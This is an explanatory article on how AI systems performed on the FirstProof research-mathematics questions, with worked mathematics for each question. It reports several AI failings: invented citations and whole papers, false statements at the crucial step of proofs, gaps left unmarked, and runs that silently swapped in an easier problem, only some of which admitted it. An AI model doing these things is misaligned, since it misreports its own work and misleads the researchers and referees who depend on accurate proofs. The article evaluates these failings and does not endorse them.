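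The answer contained no citation for this insight. Kolda writes in her essay that the two AI systems' answers were so similar that she suspected both relied on a known result. She searched the web for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" (a matvec is a matrix-vector product) and found the main idea in *Fast Kronecker product kernel methods via generalized vec trick* (Airola and Pahikkala, 2016).

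That paper is about predicting relationships between pairs, for example whether a drug acts on a certain protein. One matrix describes how similar the drugs are to each other, another does the same for the proteins, and their Kronecker product compares whole pairs. If the data cover every possible pair, a well-known identity called the "vec trick" makes the multiplication fast:

(Nᵀ ⊗ M) vec(Q) = vec(MQN).

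The left side involves a huge matrix, while the right side needs only two multiplications of small matrices. Airola and Pahikkala extended the trick to data that cover only some of the pairs, a difficulty also posed by the missing entries in Kolda's array. Their method first multiplies by one of the small matrices and then computes only the results it needs. Putting the sizes from Question 10 into their formula for the amount of computation gives n²r + qr, the figure in the example above.

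The technique was known in its own field. *Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) restates the theorem and builds on it, and *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick* (June 2026) extends the method further. But these papers are about machine learning on pairs of objects, so someone working on tensor decompositions could easily miss them. Kolda writes that AI systems can often use a published solution even when it is "couched in different nomenclature", and her own question seems to be an example.

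It's still not certain that the systems took the idea from the literature. Their answers could be similar because both had learned the same published technique, or because the shortcut is the natural thing to do once someone notices the repeated calculations, as Kolda's "obvious in hindsight" suggests. She isn't sure that the 2016 paper is the only source.

In her essay, Kolda described the AI solution as "plagiarizing existing literature", but she still counted the question as solved. She plans to borrow from the solution in her own work and hopes to credit the ideas better.

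### What the two successes have in common

Other AI systems could also answer questions 9 and 10 in the week after the release. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the six questions that Aletheia solved, and OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) lists both among the company's likely correct attempts.

The precedents probably help to explain this. The 2024 theorem was close to the statement in Question 9 and pointed to the right equations, but the AI proof of the harder half took another route. For Question 10, the 2016 paper contained the main idea of the improvement, and the systems mostly had to recognize that a method for pairs of objects also fits an array with missing entries. Both results are therefore stronger evidence that the systems could adapt known ideas than that they could come up with new ones. But a precedent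 did not guarantee success. The runs that got Question 9 wrong could have drawn on the same 2024 paper, and they still concluded that the equations do not exist.

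## Where did the systems come close, and what was missing?

The systems came close on Questions 5, 8 and 2. On Question 5, by Andrew Blumberg, they found the right theorem but left parts of the proof vague. On Question 8, by Mohammed Abouzaid, they smoothed a surface correctly near each corner but did not show that the smoothed pieces fit together. On Question 2, by Paul Nelson, the best answer reduced the problem to a single integral but then relied on a false claim about that integral. An expert could repair the proofs for Questions 5 and 8 without changing the plan, but the answer to Question 2 needs a new argument for its main step.

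### Question 5: the right theorem with a loose proof

Blumberg's question is about spectra, which algebraic topologists use as a more manageable substitute for spaces. The connectivity of a spectrum is, roughly, the lowest dimension in which it has nontrivial structure. A sphere of dimension n has connectivity n, and every spectrum with connectivity at least n can be built from spheres of dimension n or more.

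A G-spectrum also has a finite group G of symmetries acting on it. Topologists build G-spectra from spheres whose coordinates the symmetries can permute. The slice filtration sorts G-spectra into levels by the dimensions of the spheres needed to build them.

A transfer system specifies which permutations are allowed. For each subgroup H of G, it lists the "admissible" subgroups K of H, and H may permute coordinates the way it permutes the cosets of K. Blumberg asked for a version of the slice filtration that uses only the allowed spheres, and for a test of where a G-spectrum E falls in it. The test had to use the geometric fixed points Φᴴ(E), an ordinary spectrum that captures the part of E that H leaves in place.

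In the solution by Blumberg, Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson, E is at level n or higher exactly when every subgroup H of G satisfies

[H : χ(H)] · conn(Φᴴ(E)) ≥ n.

Here conn is the connectivity, χ(H) is the smallest admissible subgroup of H, and [H : χ(H)] is the size of H divided by the size of χ(H).

For example, let G have two elements and act on a two-dimensional sphere by swapping its two coordinates. The points with equal coordinates stay fixed and form a one-dimensional sphere. If the transfer system allows the swap, χ(G) is the trivial subgroup and the formula gives 2 · 1 = 2 for H = G. It also gives 2 when H is the trivial subgroup, so the sphere is at level 2. If the transfer system doesn't allow the swap, χ(G) = G and the formula gives only 1 · 1 = 1 for H = G, so the sphere is at level 1.

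The best answers from Gemini and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave essentially this definition and theorem. Blumberg writes in the paper by Abouzaid and colleagues that the proofs in these answers, like the human solution, followed the outline of a 2018 paper by Hill and Carolyn Yarnall, which covers the case where all permutations are allowed.

One half of the proof is fairly easy. If E is one of the allowed spheres, the symmetries permute its coordinates within sets called orbits, and each orbit contributes one dimension to the fixed points. No allowed orbit has more than [G : χ(G)] members, so the dimension of the sphere is at most [G : χ(G)] times the dimension of its fixed points.

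The other half has to show that allowed spheres of dimension n or more can build any E that passes the test. The usual method splits E into a part that comes from smaller subgroups, which induction handles, and a part that only the whole group G can detect. If the second part has connectivity k, one takes k copies of the largest allowed orbit. This gives a sphere of dimension k · [G : χ(G)], which is at least n because E passed the test, and its fixed points have dimension k, as required.

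Blumberg called Gemini's version of this half "more of a sketch than an argument". ChatGPT claimed to work in a variant of the usual setting that depends on the transfer system, but it was not careful about what this requires, so some of its later statements lacked hypotheses. It also used the term "geometric objects" from Hill and Yarnall's paper without defining it.

Blumberg didn't report a false step in either of these answers. The human solution also relies on the earlier paper and describes the proof of its main theorem as essentially Hill and Yarnall's. But it defines its terms and proves the statements that change when some permutations are no longer allowed.

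A later attempt suggests that an AI system could supply the missing details. Feng and colleagues ran their research agent Aletheia on the same base model as Gemini 3 Deep Think, and it wrote out the harder half in full, using the sphere described above. Every expert they consulted accepted the proof. When run on a different base model, Aletheia used an outdated definition of the slice filtration, and the reviewers classed that answer as a misinterpretation without checking the rest. They also considered the question's wording ambiguous, so choosing the right definition was part of the task.

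### Invented citations

Other runs on Question 5 were much worse. Some cited nonexistent lemmas from a well-known paper by Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel, and the run that invented a paper attributed the result to it. Some also contained seriously false statements, for example about which spectra satisfy the tom Dieck splitting, a standard formula for fixed points.

Blumberg's accounts differ on how often this happened. He mentioned one invented paper in his written comment, but in Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), an interview published a week after the solutions came out, he recalled that "a bunch of them hallucinated whole papers". The written comment is more specific and probably more reliable. He also said in the interview that he would have considered the answers "a good start" from a graduate student.

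A bad citation does more harm when more of the proof depends on it. In one answer from the second batch of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited a smooth construction to the wrong paper, but the referees asked for only minor revisions because the reference was easy to correct. In another, a harness from UCLA presented two key steps as consequences of published work. The referees found a counterexample to one of these steps, and the answer was rejected.

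Newer systems still had citation problems in June. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in 12 of the 39 answers in the second batch, referees found at least one citation that was wrong, did not support the claim or was invented. Six of the 12 were among ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers. The three harnesses had two each, although they tried to check their citations.

### Question 8: corners that don't fit together

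Question 8 is set in four-dimensional space with coordinates (q₁, q₂, p₁, p₂). Two vectors span a parallelogram, which casts one shadow on the (p₁, q₁) plane and another on the (p₂, q₂) plane. For each pair of vectors, the symplectic form ω gives the sum of the two shadows' signed areas. A flat face is Lagrangian if ω is zero for every pair of vectors in it, and a smooth surface is Lagrangian if this holds for each of its tangent planes.

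Abouzaid's question is about a surface made of flat Lagrangian faces, with exactly four meeting at every vertex. He asked whether such a surface is always the limit of a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that is also a Hamiltonian isotopy (a type of motion that preserves ω), and the answer is yes.

The condition of four faces makes each vertex easy to handle. If the edges have directions v₁, v₂, u₁ and u₂, in order around the vertex, then ω is zero for each neighbouring pair, because neighbouring edges lie in a common face. For the opposite pairs, ω(v₁, u₁) and ω(v₂, u₂) can each be zero only if the corner is flat. A linear change of coordinates that preserves ω then turns the corner into a standard one, the product of two L-shapes, each made up of the positive axes in one of the two coordinate planes.

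One can now round off each L-shape into a smooth curve, and the product of two such curves is a smooth surface. This surface is Lagrangian because each tangent plane is spanned by one vector from each coordinate plane, so its projection onto either coordinate plane is a line, which has no area.

The two best AI answers correctly showed that a smoothing exists near every vertex, using essentially the same linear algebra as Abouzaid's solution.

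The rounding at each vertex continues along its edges, in that vertex's own coordinates. Each edge is therefore rounded from both ends, and the two roundings generally don't match where they meet. Averaging the two surfaces doesn't fix the mismatch, because the average of two Lagrangian surfaces need not be Lagrangian.

Both AI answers skipped this problem, and each contained a false step as a result:

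- With the prompt that allowed web search, the system claimed that one can choose neighbourhoods of the edges and of the vertices that do not overlap. But an edge ends at a vertex, so any neighbourhood of the whole edge overlaps every neighbourhood of that vertex. If one stops short of the vertex, part of the edge can be left without a smoothing.
- With the no-internet prompt, the system smoothed the vertices first and then applied a separate move to the edges. The edge move needs two flat faces meeting along a line, but near the vertices the first move had already changed that shape.

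### How Abouzaid joins the pieces

Abouzaid's solution blends functions instead of surfaces. The idea is easiest to see in a lower dimension, in the plane. An L-shape rotated by 45 degrees is the graph of y = |x|, which is the derivative of h(x) = x|x|/2. A function f is called a smoothing function if h + f is smooth. The graph of the derivative of h + f is then a smooth curve that can replace the corner.

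Suppose f₁ and f₂ are two smoothing functions, perhaps from the two ends of an edge, and ρ is a smooth function that changes gradually from 1 to 0. Blending f₁ and f₂ gives another smoothing function, because

h + ρf₁ + (1 − ρ)f₂ = ρ(h + f₁) + (1 − ρ)(h + f₂),

and everything on the right is smooth. The same calculation works for the surface in four dimensions, where the graph of a function's derivative is always Lagrangian. Blending therefore can't break the Lagrangian condition.

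A graph needs a "vertical" direction, and no single direction works for the whole surface, so Abouzaid chooses a Lagrangian plane through each point to play this role. Near a vertex, the planes are all parallel. He proves that the set of suitable planes along an edge is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a point within itself, so one can always pass continuously from the choice at one end to the choice at the other. The AI answers lacked this compatibility check. Abouzaid also has to show that smoothing functions with very small derivatives exist, because the planes start to cross each other away from the surface.

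Abouzaid writes that the errors in the AI answers "can be repaired at the cost of significant computations of changes of coordinates", but that these computations would become extremely burdensome in any generalisation. His own proof avoids most of them, and experts can readily extend it to other symplectic spaces of any dimension. He wanted a proof that could be extended because the result is part of a larger project on using computers to explore conjectures in symplectic topology. A repaired AI proof would answer the question as asked, but it would be much less useful for that project.

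Aletheia had trouble with the same step. Three experts read one of its two proofs quickly and all passed it, but Feng and colleagues downgraded it to "inadequate" after a closer reading. Five of seven experts accepted the other proof. The remaining two wanted more detail, and a comment representing their view singled out the step that extends the smoothings from the vertices along the edges.

### Question 2: one function for every representation

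Question 2 is about matrices whose entries come from a field such as the p-adic numbers, where two numbers are close if a high power of the prime p divides their difference. A representation lets a group of these matrices act on a vector space, which here usually has infinitely many dimensions. The Whittaker model turns the vectors of a representation into functions on the group, which one can then integrate.

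Nelson takes a representation Π of the larger group GL(n+1) and a representation π of the smaller group GL(n). Let W be a function from the Whittaker model of Π and V one from the model of π. The Rankin–Selberg integral combines them:

∫ W(diag(g, 1)u_Q) V(g) |det g|^(s − 1/2) dg.

The matrix u_Q is the identity with one extra entry, Q. The size of Q depends on the conductor of π, a measure of how complicated π is. The question is whether Π has a single W such that, for every π, some V makes the integral finite and nonzero for all complex numbers s, and the answer is yes.

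In some runs, the system chose W after it knew π. This makes the problem much easier, and the solution is well known. Only some of these answers admitted that they had solved a weaker problem. (The systems also swapped Question 3 for an easier one.)

In the best run, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found a suitable W that does not depend on π. With this W, the only matrices that matter are those in GL_n(𝔬), which have integer entries (in the p-adic sense) and an inverse that does too. Their determinants have absolute value 1, so s disappears and the integral is finite. The remaining task is to find a V for which

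∫ V(g) ψ(−Q g_nn) dg ≠ 0,

where the integral runs over GL_n(𝔬), g_nn is the bottom-right entry of g, and ψ turns numbers into points on the unit circle. Nelson's solution makes the same reduction, and he calls the proof that the integral is not zero "the key point".

ChatGPT then tried to choose V so that the integrand would be constant wherever it wasn't zero. If that were possible, the integral would be a nonzero constant times a volume, and the proof would be finished.

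### A Gauss sum with five-adic numbers

The case n = 1 shows why this fails. The matrices are single numbers, and V has to be a multiple of a character χ, a function with χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). The integral becomes an average of finitely many terms, whose total is called a Gauss sum.

Take p = 5 and Q = 1/5. Let χ(a) be 1 if a is a square modulo 5, which is true of 1 and 4, and −1 if a is 2 or 3. The terms are:

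| a | χ(a) | ψ(−a/5) = e^(−2πia/5) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 − 0.951i | 0.309 − 0.951i |
| 2 | −1 | −0.809 − 0.588i | 0.809 + 0.588i |
| 3 | −1 | −0.809 + 0.588i | 0.809 − 0.588i |
| 4 | 1 | 0.309 + 0.951i | 0.309 + 0.951i |

The four products are all different, so the integrand is not constant. But their imaginary parts cancel, and they sum to √5 ≈ 2.236. The integral is their average, √5/4 ≈ 0.559, which is not zero.

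Nelson writes that the integrand is "typically" non-constant, and there are exceptions. For example, when p = 2 and Q = 1/4, the only terms are a = 1 and a = 3, and if χ(1) = 1 and χ(3) = −1, both products equal −i. But a proof has to cover every π, so a few exceptions are not enough.

For larger n, the strategy fails for a similar reason. Multiplying g by a number z multiplies V(g) by a nonzero factor that depends only on z, so if V is nonzero at one matrix, it is nonzero at all multiples of that matrix. ChatGPT relied on what it called a "standard Howe-vector existence result", which would have made V zero outside a small set. The condition in this supposed result never holds, because it contradicts the multiplication rule. Nelson found the error by looking for the first overly strong statement in the answer about where V vanishes.

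### Two proofs that the integral is not zero

Nelson proves the key point with a Fourier transform. He starts with the newvector of π, a particular V that equals 1 at the identity matrix and does not change under a subgroup K₁ of GL_n(𝔬). This subgroup consists of the matrices whose last row is (0, …, 0, 1) up to multiples of 1/Q. For a rescaled newvector, an identity of Roger Godement and Hervé Jacquet turns the oscillating integral into an integral of V over K₁ times a factor that is never zero. V is always 1 on K₁, so the new integral is the volume of K₁. ChatGPT was right that a constant integrand would be enough, but the integrand becomes constant only after the Fourier transform.

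For a unitary π, Nelson's formula gives the absolute value of the integral as |Q|^(n/2) times the volume of K₁. In the example, Q = 1/5 has 5-adic absolute value 5. K₁ contains the invertible integers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 5, which are a quarter of all the invertible integers, so its volume is 1/4. The formula gives √5 · 1/4, the same as the direct calculation.

Aletheia found a different proof, starting from the same integral as ChatGPT. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the integral is zero for the newvector and all its translates by matrices in GL_n(𝔬). A finite version of Fourier analysis then produces a nonzero vector fixed by a larger group than K₁. The definition of the conductor rules this out, so at least one of the integrals is not zero. Feng and colleagues call the solution flawless apart from two citations that needed more precise references. This proof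 shows that the first half of ChatGPT's argument was sound and the second half needed a different idea.

OpenAI also misjudged its own answer to this question. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company first thought the answer was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after reading the organizers' comments and further analysis from other mathematicians.

### Should a repairable proof count as solved?

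A gap is a step that lacks a sufficient argument, though it may be true. A fatal error is a false step that the rest of the proof needs. The difference is not always clear in practice. Both AI answers to Question 8 contain false statements, but a longer argument can replace them. In Question 2, ChatGPT's false statement was its only argument that the integral is not zero.

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues gave referees a test for telling minor from major revisions. A revision was minor, and the answer passed, if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error and would not need to check the correction. An answer needed major revisions if fixing it would take significant work. Referees rejected an answer if its strategy was not clearly salvageable.

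By that standard, the answers to Question 8 would probably need major revisions, since few referees would accept a long computation they had not seen. The answers to Question 5 are harder to classify. Adding ChatGPT's missing definition seems like a minor revision, but supplying its missing hypotheses and completing Gemini's sketch of the harder half could be major ones. ChatGPT's answer to Question 2 would probably be rejected, although a generous referee might ask for major revisions because the reduction is worth keeping.

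There is a reasonable case for counting repairable proofs. Mathematicians often submit papers with gaps, and fixing them is part of peer review. They also leave out routine details on purpose, and Abouzaid notes that his own solution includes some he would normally omit. Someone who needed the result of Question 8 for their research would be much better off with the AI answer than with nothing.

The prompts asked for rigorous and complete answers, but the systems didn't mark the steps they had failed to prove. A reader has to find the gap before judging whether it can be filled. The gap also tends to be in the hard part. Referees in the second batch repeatedly found that AI answers treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the most difficult ones. The answers to Questions 2 and 8 fit this pattern, since each laid correct groundwork and then made a false claim at the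 most important step.

Experts who agree about the mathematics can also disagree about whether a proof counts as correct. Feng and colleagues counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. The seven experts split over Question 8, but Feng and colleagues found that none of them had identified an error in the accepted proof. The experts differed on how much revision counts as minor.

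*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a later review, contains a similar disagreement. One assessment of a chapter recommends minor revisions and another recommends major ones, though neither confirms an error. The audit classifies the chapter as "verification incomplete" and warns against averaging the two recommendations into one score. That label would also fit Gemini's answer to Question 5, but not the answers to Questions 8 and 2, where the organizers had found false steps.

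A question should therefore count as solved only if its proof needs at most minor revisions. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by the developers of a harness in the second batch, applies this rule to their own results and counts an answer that needed major revisions as partial progress. By the same rule, the systems did not solve Questions 2 and 8 in the preliminary tests. Question 5 is borderline, and Blumberg did not count it as solved.

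## When did the systems sidestep the question or rely on something unproved?

On Question 1, written by Martin Hairer, one answer relied on a rough sketch from his homepage as if it were a finished proof, and other runs started from a false statement. On Question 3, written by Lauren Williams, the best answer violated a condition in the question, and other answers solved an older problem instead.

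### Question 1: a random field and its shifted copy

The Φ⁴₃ measure describes what happens to random numbers placed on a grid of points in a three-dimensional box as the grid becomes infinitely fine. *Perturbation theory for the Φ43 measure* (2022), a set of talk slides, gives each pattern of numbers an energy. The energy includes the fourth power of each number, and it is high if neighbouring numbers differ a lot or if the numbers are far from zero. The probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−energy), so high-energy patterns are unlikely. Without the fourth powers, the result would be the free field, which follows a bell curve and is much easier to analyse.

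In the limit, the field is so rough that it has no definite value at any point. Only its averages are defined, and its square is infinite. To define the fourth powers, mathematicians have to subtract constants that grow without bound as the grid gets finer. The answer to Question 1 depends on one of these constants, which grows only logarithmically.

Two measures are equivalent, or have the same null sets, if they assign probability zero to the same events. They are mutually singular if some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. For ten tosses, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time give equivalent measures, because either coin could produce any sequence. For infinitely many tosses, the measures are mutually singular, because the share of heads tends to 50 percent for one coin and 60 percent for the other. A random field also involves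 infinitely many numbers, so small differences can add up in the same way.

Hairer asked whether the Φ⁴₃ measure stays equivalent to itself when one adds a fixed smooth function ψ to every field. It doesn't, because the shifted and unshifted measures are mutually singular unless ψ is zero everywhere. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni explain in their solution, which Abouzaid and colleagues reproduce, that three is the borderline dimension for this property.

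### The constant that separates the two measures

To prove singularity, one has to find an event that tells the two measures apart. Hairer and Peroni remove all frequencies above N from a field u, which leaves a smooth function u_N, and they study the expression

Q_N(u) = u_N³ − 3c_N u_N + 9d_N u_N.

Here c_N is the average square of the free field after the same cut, and d_N is a second constant that grows at least as fast as log N. For a field u from the Φ⁴₃ measure, the integral of Q_N(u)ψ over the box, divided by (log N)^γ with γ between 1/2 and 1, tends to zero with probability one.

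Now add ψ to the field. Apart from a negligible effect of the frequency cut on ψ, multiplying out the cube gives

Q_N(u + ψ) = Q_N(u) + 3ψ(u_N² − c_N) + 3ψ²u_N + ψ³ + 9d_N ψ.

After the division, the first term on the right tends to zero, as before. The next three terms have finite limits, so dividing them by a power of log N also sends them to zero. The last term contributes 9d_N times the integral of ψ², which grows at least like log N, so it still tends to infinity after the division. The result therefore tends to zero with probability one under the original measure and with probability zero under the shifted one.

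The choice of γ works because the random fluctuations in the cube grow only like the square root of log N, so dividing by a slightly larger power of log N removes them but leaves the last term growing. That term grows so slowly that a simulation would be of little help. With γ = 3/4, the factor (log N)^(1/4) is about 1.9 when N is a million and only about 3.9 when N is 10¹⁰⁰.

A plausible outline for Question 1 can leave out most of the difficulty by relying on a formal density of the shifted measure relative to the original. The logarithmic constant makes this density blow up, which suggests the right answer but doesn't prove it, because measures can converge even when the formulas for their densities do not. Hairer and Peroni give the example of densities e^(−f) on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(x) = c_n + n cos(nx). These exponents have no limit as n grows, but for suitable constants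 c_n the measures converge to the uniform distribution.

### A sketch that GPT-Pro cited as a proof

Hairer doesn't name the note that GPT-Pro quoted in place of a proof. It is probably "Φ⁴₃ is orthogonal to GFF" (GFF stands for Gaussian free field), an unpublished 2017 note on his website. *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs* (Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, 2024) cites it. Judging by its title, the note mainly compares the Φ⁴₃ measure with the free field rather than with its own shifts.

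GPT-Pro had better material to work with. In a paper online since September 2024, Hairer and colleagues built on the 2017 note and fully proved that the Φ⁴₃ measure and the free field are mutually singular. The solution to Question 1 relies strongly on the paper's ideas, and two of the solution's technical lemmas are close variants of lemmas in the paper. Howlett calls the question "contaminated" but points out that the systems still failed to fill in the gaps.

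Filling them in would have taken substantial work, because the comparison with the free field is less delicate in three dimensions, which is safely above its borderline dimension of 8/3. However, an internal OpenAI model did this work in a proof it produced by 13 February, which uses nearly the same cubic expression.

### A valid argument from a false premise

In other runs on Question 1, the system assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field and concluded that it is also equivalent to its shifted copy. Hairer reports only the premise and the conclusion, and calls the deduction correct. The standard way to get from one to the other is as follows:

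1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field. This is the false premise.
2. The free field is equivalent to the free field shifted by ψ. This is true for every smooth ψ and follows from the Cameron–Martin theorem, which determines the shifts that preserve the null sets of a Gaussian measure.
3. Adding ψ on both sides of step 1 shows that the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the shifted free field.
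4. The Φ⁴₃ measure is therefore equivalent to the free field, which is equivalent to the shifted free field, which is equivalent to the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure.

In two dimensions, step 1 is true and the argument is a complete proof. The system may have carried this fact over to three dimensions, where James Glimm had shown in 1968 that the interacting theory is not equivalent to the free one.

Correcting the false premise in step 1 would have removed the argument for "yes" but would not have proved that the answer is "no". If one lets the dimension vary continuously, as Hairer and Peroni do informally, then between dimensions 8/3 and 3 the Φ⁴ measure is singular to the free field but still equivalent to its own shifts.

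### Question 3: a random process with a prescribed outcome

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. A distribution over the states is stationary if one more move leaves it unchanged. Under mild conditions, the share of time the chain spends in each state tends to that state's probability in the stationary distribution.

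In Question 3, Williams asked for a Markov chain whose states are the rearrangements of a list λ of different whole numbers that includes 0 but not 1, such as (3, 2, 0). Each rearrangement μ has a polynomial F\*_μ, its interpolation ASEP polynomial, and these add up to the interpolation Macdonald polynomial P\*_λ. The stationary probability of each μ had to be F\*_μ/P\*_λ, with the parameter q set to 1.

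*A combinatorial formula for Interpolation Macdonald polynomials* (Ben Dali and Williams, 2025) traces P\*_λ to work by Friedrich Knop and Siddhartha Sahi in 1996. The polynomial is defined purely by algebra, through a list of points where it must be zero, so finding a simple random process that produces these polynomials would be a real discovery.

A Markov chain with the required stationary distribution always exists, because one can ignore the current state and jump to each μ with probability F\*_μ/P\*_λ. To exclude such uninformative answers, Williams asked for a "nontrivial" chain and defined this to mean that its transition probabilities are not described using the polynomials F\*_μ.

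### The Metropolis–Hastings answer

The best AI answer used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe for building a Markov chain with any desired stationary distribution. In its simplest form, the chain proposes a move to another state and accepts it with probability

min(1, target probability of the new state / target probability of the current state).

Suppose there are two states, A with target probability 1/3 and B with 2/3, and the chain always proposes the other state. From A, the ratio is 2, so it always moves to B. From B, the ratio is 1/2, so it moves to A half the time. If the chain starts at A, its probability of being at A on successive steps is 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, which approaches 1/3. The target is stationary because the flow from A to B, 1/3 × 1, equals the flow back, 2/3 × 1/2.

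Writing down these rules requires knowing that B is twice as likely as A. In Question 3, the ratio would be F\*_ν/F\*_μ for a move from μ to ν. P\*_λ cancels, but the F\* polynomials, which the question bars, remain.

Some answers replaced the polynomials in this recipe with an equivalent formula that Ben Dali and Williams had published in October 2025. The formula sums the weights of "signed multiline queues", which are stacked rows of labelled balls joined by strands. The question did not literally forbid this substitution, but Williams counted it as a slight variant of the trivial solution. She was right to, because the formula is just another way of computing F\*_μ.

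The correct answer to Question 3 is yes, and a Metropolis–Hastings chain would be a valid example if the question did not include the word "nontrivial". A grader who checked only for a "yes" would have passed an answer that gave this chain.

### The older problem

The systems also often replaced the interpolation polynomials with the ordinary ASEP and Macdonald polynomials, which consist of the highest-degree terms of the interpolation versions. Ayyer, Martin and Williams (2024) had already solved that problem in *The inhomogeneous t-PushTASEP and Macdonald polynomials at q=1*. In some runs on Question 2, the systems also solved an easier problem than the one posed.

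The t-Push TASEP, the process that Ayyer and colleagues used, places the numbers of the list on a ring as labelled particles, with 0 for an empty site. The particle at site j starts moving clockwise with probability proportional to 1/x_j, where x_j is a given parameter of that site. Whenever it reaches a particle with a smaller label, or the empty site, it passes by with probability t and settles there with probability 1 − t. If it settles on another particle's site, the displaced particle moves under the same rule, and this continues until a particle settles at the empty site.

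### What Williams and Ben Dali added

Williams's own solution, written with Houcine Ben Dali, keeps these moves as its first step, changes the bell probabilities and adds a second step. The first step leaves site j, where the bell rang, empty. The second step treats the empty slot as a particle with label 0, which goes to site 1 and travels clockwise towards j. On the way it may settle at a site and push out the particle there, which then travels on towards j and may push out others. Unlike in the first step, a particle can push out one with a larger label, and no particle can travel round the ring more than once.

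For a ring of n sites, a travelling particle pushes out a particle at site k with probability

- t^(1−n)(1 − t)/(x_k − t^(2−n)) if the label at the site is at least as large as its own, and
- (1 − t)x_k/(x_k − t^(2−n)) if it is smaller.

These rules involve only t, x_k and a comparison of two labels. The bell probabilities are also built from simple factors such as x_k − t^(1−n).

The smallest case has two sites and the list (2, 0), so its two states are (2, 0) and (0, 2). With t = 1/2 and x₁ = x₂ = 3, the bell rings at site 1 with probability 1/3 and at site 2 with probability 2/3, and the empty slot pushes out a particle at site 1 with probability 1/2.

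- From (2, 0), a bell at site 1 sends the particle to site 2. A bell at site 2 does nothing at first, but in the second step the empty slot pushes the particle to site 2 half the time. The total chance of a change is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.
- From (0, 2), a bell at site 1 has no effect. A bell at site 2 sends the particle to site 1, and half the time the second step pushes it back. The chance of a change is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

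Here F\* is 3 for (2, 0) and 6 for (0, 2), so the target probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, as in the Metropolis–Hastings example. The table compares the three processes for these values.

| | Metropolis–Hastings | Ordinary t-Push TASEP | Ben Dali and Williams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of leaving (2, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Chance of leaving (0, 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Stationary probability of (2, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
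| Do the rules use the target? | Yes | No | No |

The ordinary process gives the wrong probabilities because it lacks the second step. When the x's are very large, the second step almost never changes anything and the two processes are nearly the same, so the older problem is a limiting case of the new one.

With ten sites, there are 3,628,800 states, and each F\*_μ is a polynomial in ten variables of degree at least 54. A Metropolis–Hastings chain uses ratios of these polynomials, while Ben Dali and Williams's particles still follow only the local rules above. Using the target in the rules may seem harmless with two sites because the target is so simple in that case.

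The systems had found both main parts of the human solution. The first step of that solution is the process from the older problem, and the proof uses the signed multiline queue formula that some answers inserted into Metropolis–Hastings. Ben Dali and Williams split that formula row by row and showed that ordinary rows correspond to the first step and signed rows to the second. They later extended the result to lists with repeated numbers in *A probabilistic interpretation for interpolation Macdonald polynomials* (2026).

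## When did the systems pursue a proof that could not work, or give none?

The systems followed strategies that cannot succeed on Question 4, by Nikhil Srivastava, and Question 7, by Shmuel Weinberger. Filling in details would not have helped these attempts, unlike those on Questions 5 and 8. On Question 6, by Daniel Spielman, Gemini 3 Deep Think produced a purported proof with a vague ending, and GPT-5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer.

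### Question 4: adding the roots of two polynomials

Srivastava's question is about the finite free convolution p ⊞ q, which combines two polynomials p and q of degree n whose roots are all real. Each one-to-one pairing of the roots of p with the roots of q gives a polynomial whose roots are the n sums of the paired roots. The convolution is the average of these polynomials over all pairings. J. L. Walsh proved in 1922 that its roots are real too.

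The quantity Φ measures how tightly roots crowd together. For each root, add up 1/(this root − other root) over all the other roots. The n results make up the polynomial's score vector, and Φ is the sum of their squares. If two roots nearly coincide, Φ is huge, so 1/Φ is large only when the roots are well spread out. Srivastava asked whether

1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q)

always holds. It does, as D. Shlyakhtenko had conjectured.

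For n = 2, the two sides of the inequality are equal. If the roots are a distance d apart, the score vector is (1/d, −1/d), so Φ = 2/d² and 1/Φ = d²/2. If p has roots ±1.5 and q has roots ±2, their gaps are 3 and 4. Adding the roots in pairs gives ±3.5 under one pairing and ±0.5 under the other. The average of the corresponding polynomials, x² − 12.25 and x² − 0.25, is x² − 6.25, whose roots ±2.5 are 5 apart. The squared gaps add (9 + 16 = 25), so both sides equal 12.5.

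Degree 3 takes only a little more work. Shifting all the roots doesn't change Φ, so we can assume they sum to zero and write the polynomial as x³ − sx + r. A short calculation gives

1/Φ = 2s/9 − 3r²/(2s²),

and the convolution simply adds the two values of s and the two values of r. The inequality then reduces to

((r₁ + r₂)/(s₁ + s₂))² ≤ (r₁/s₁)² + (r₂/s₂)².

When the roots are real, s₁ and s₂ are positive, so the fraction on the left lies between r₁/s₁ and r₂/s₂. Its square therefore can't be larger than the sum of their squares.

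From degree 4 on, the coefficients no longer just add. In degree 4, for example, the constant term of p ⊞ q also includes one-sixth of the product of the two x² coefficients. Only one run in the tests, by GPT-5.2 Pro with the no-internet prompt, attempted the general case of n ≥ 4.

### The proof that GPT-5.2 Pro tried to copy

There is a similar inequality for random variables, the Stam inequality, and Nelson Blachman published a short proof of it in 1965. Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier (2026), in *Finite Free Information Inequalities*, the full paper behind Question 4, review his argument before adapting it:

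1. The score of a random variable X with density ρ is ρ′/ρ, and its Fisher information I(X) is the average of the squared score. For a bell curve, I(X) is 1 divided by the variance.
2. Let X and Y be independent and let Z = X + Y. The score of Z at a value z equals the average score of X over all the cases in which X + Y = z. The same is true of Y.
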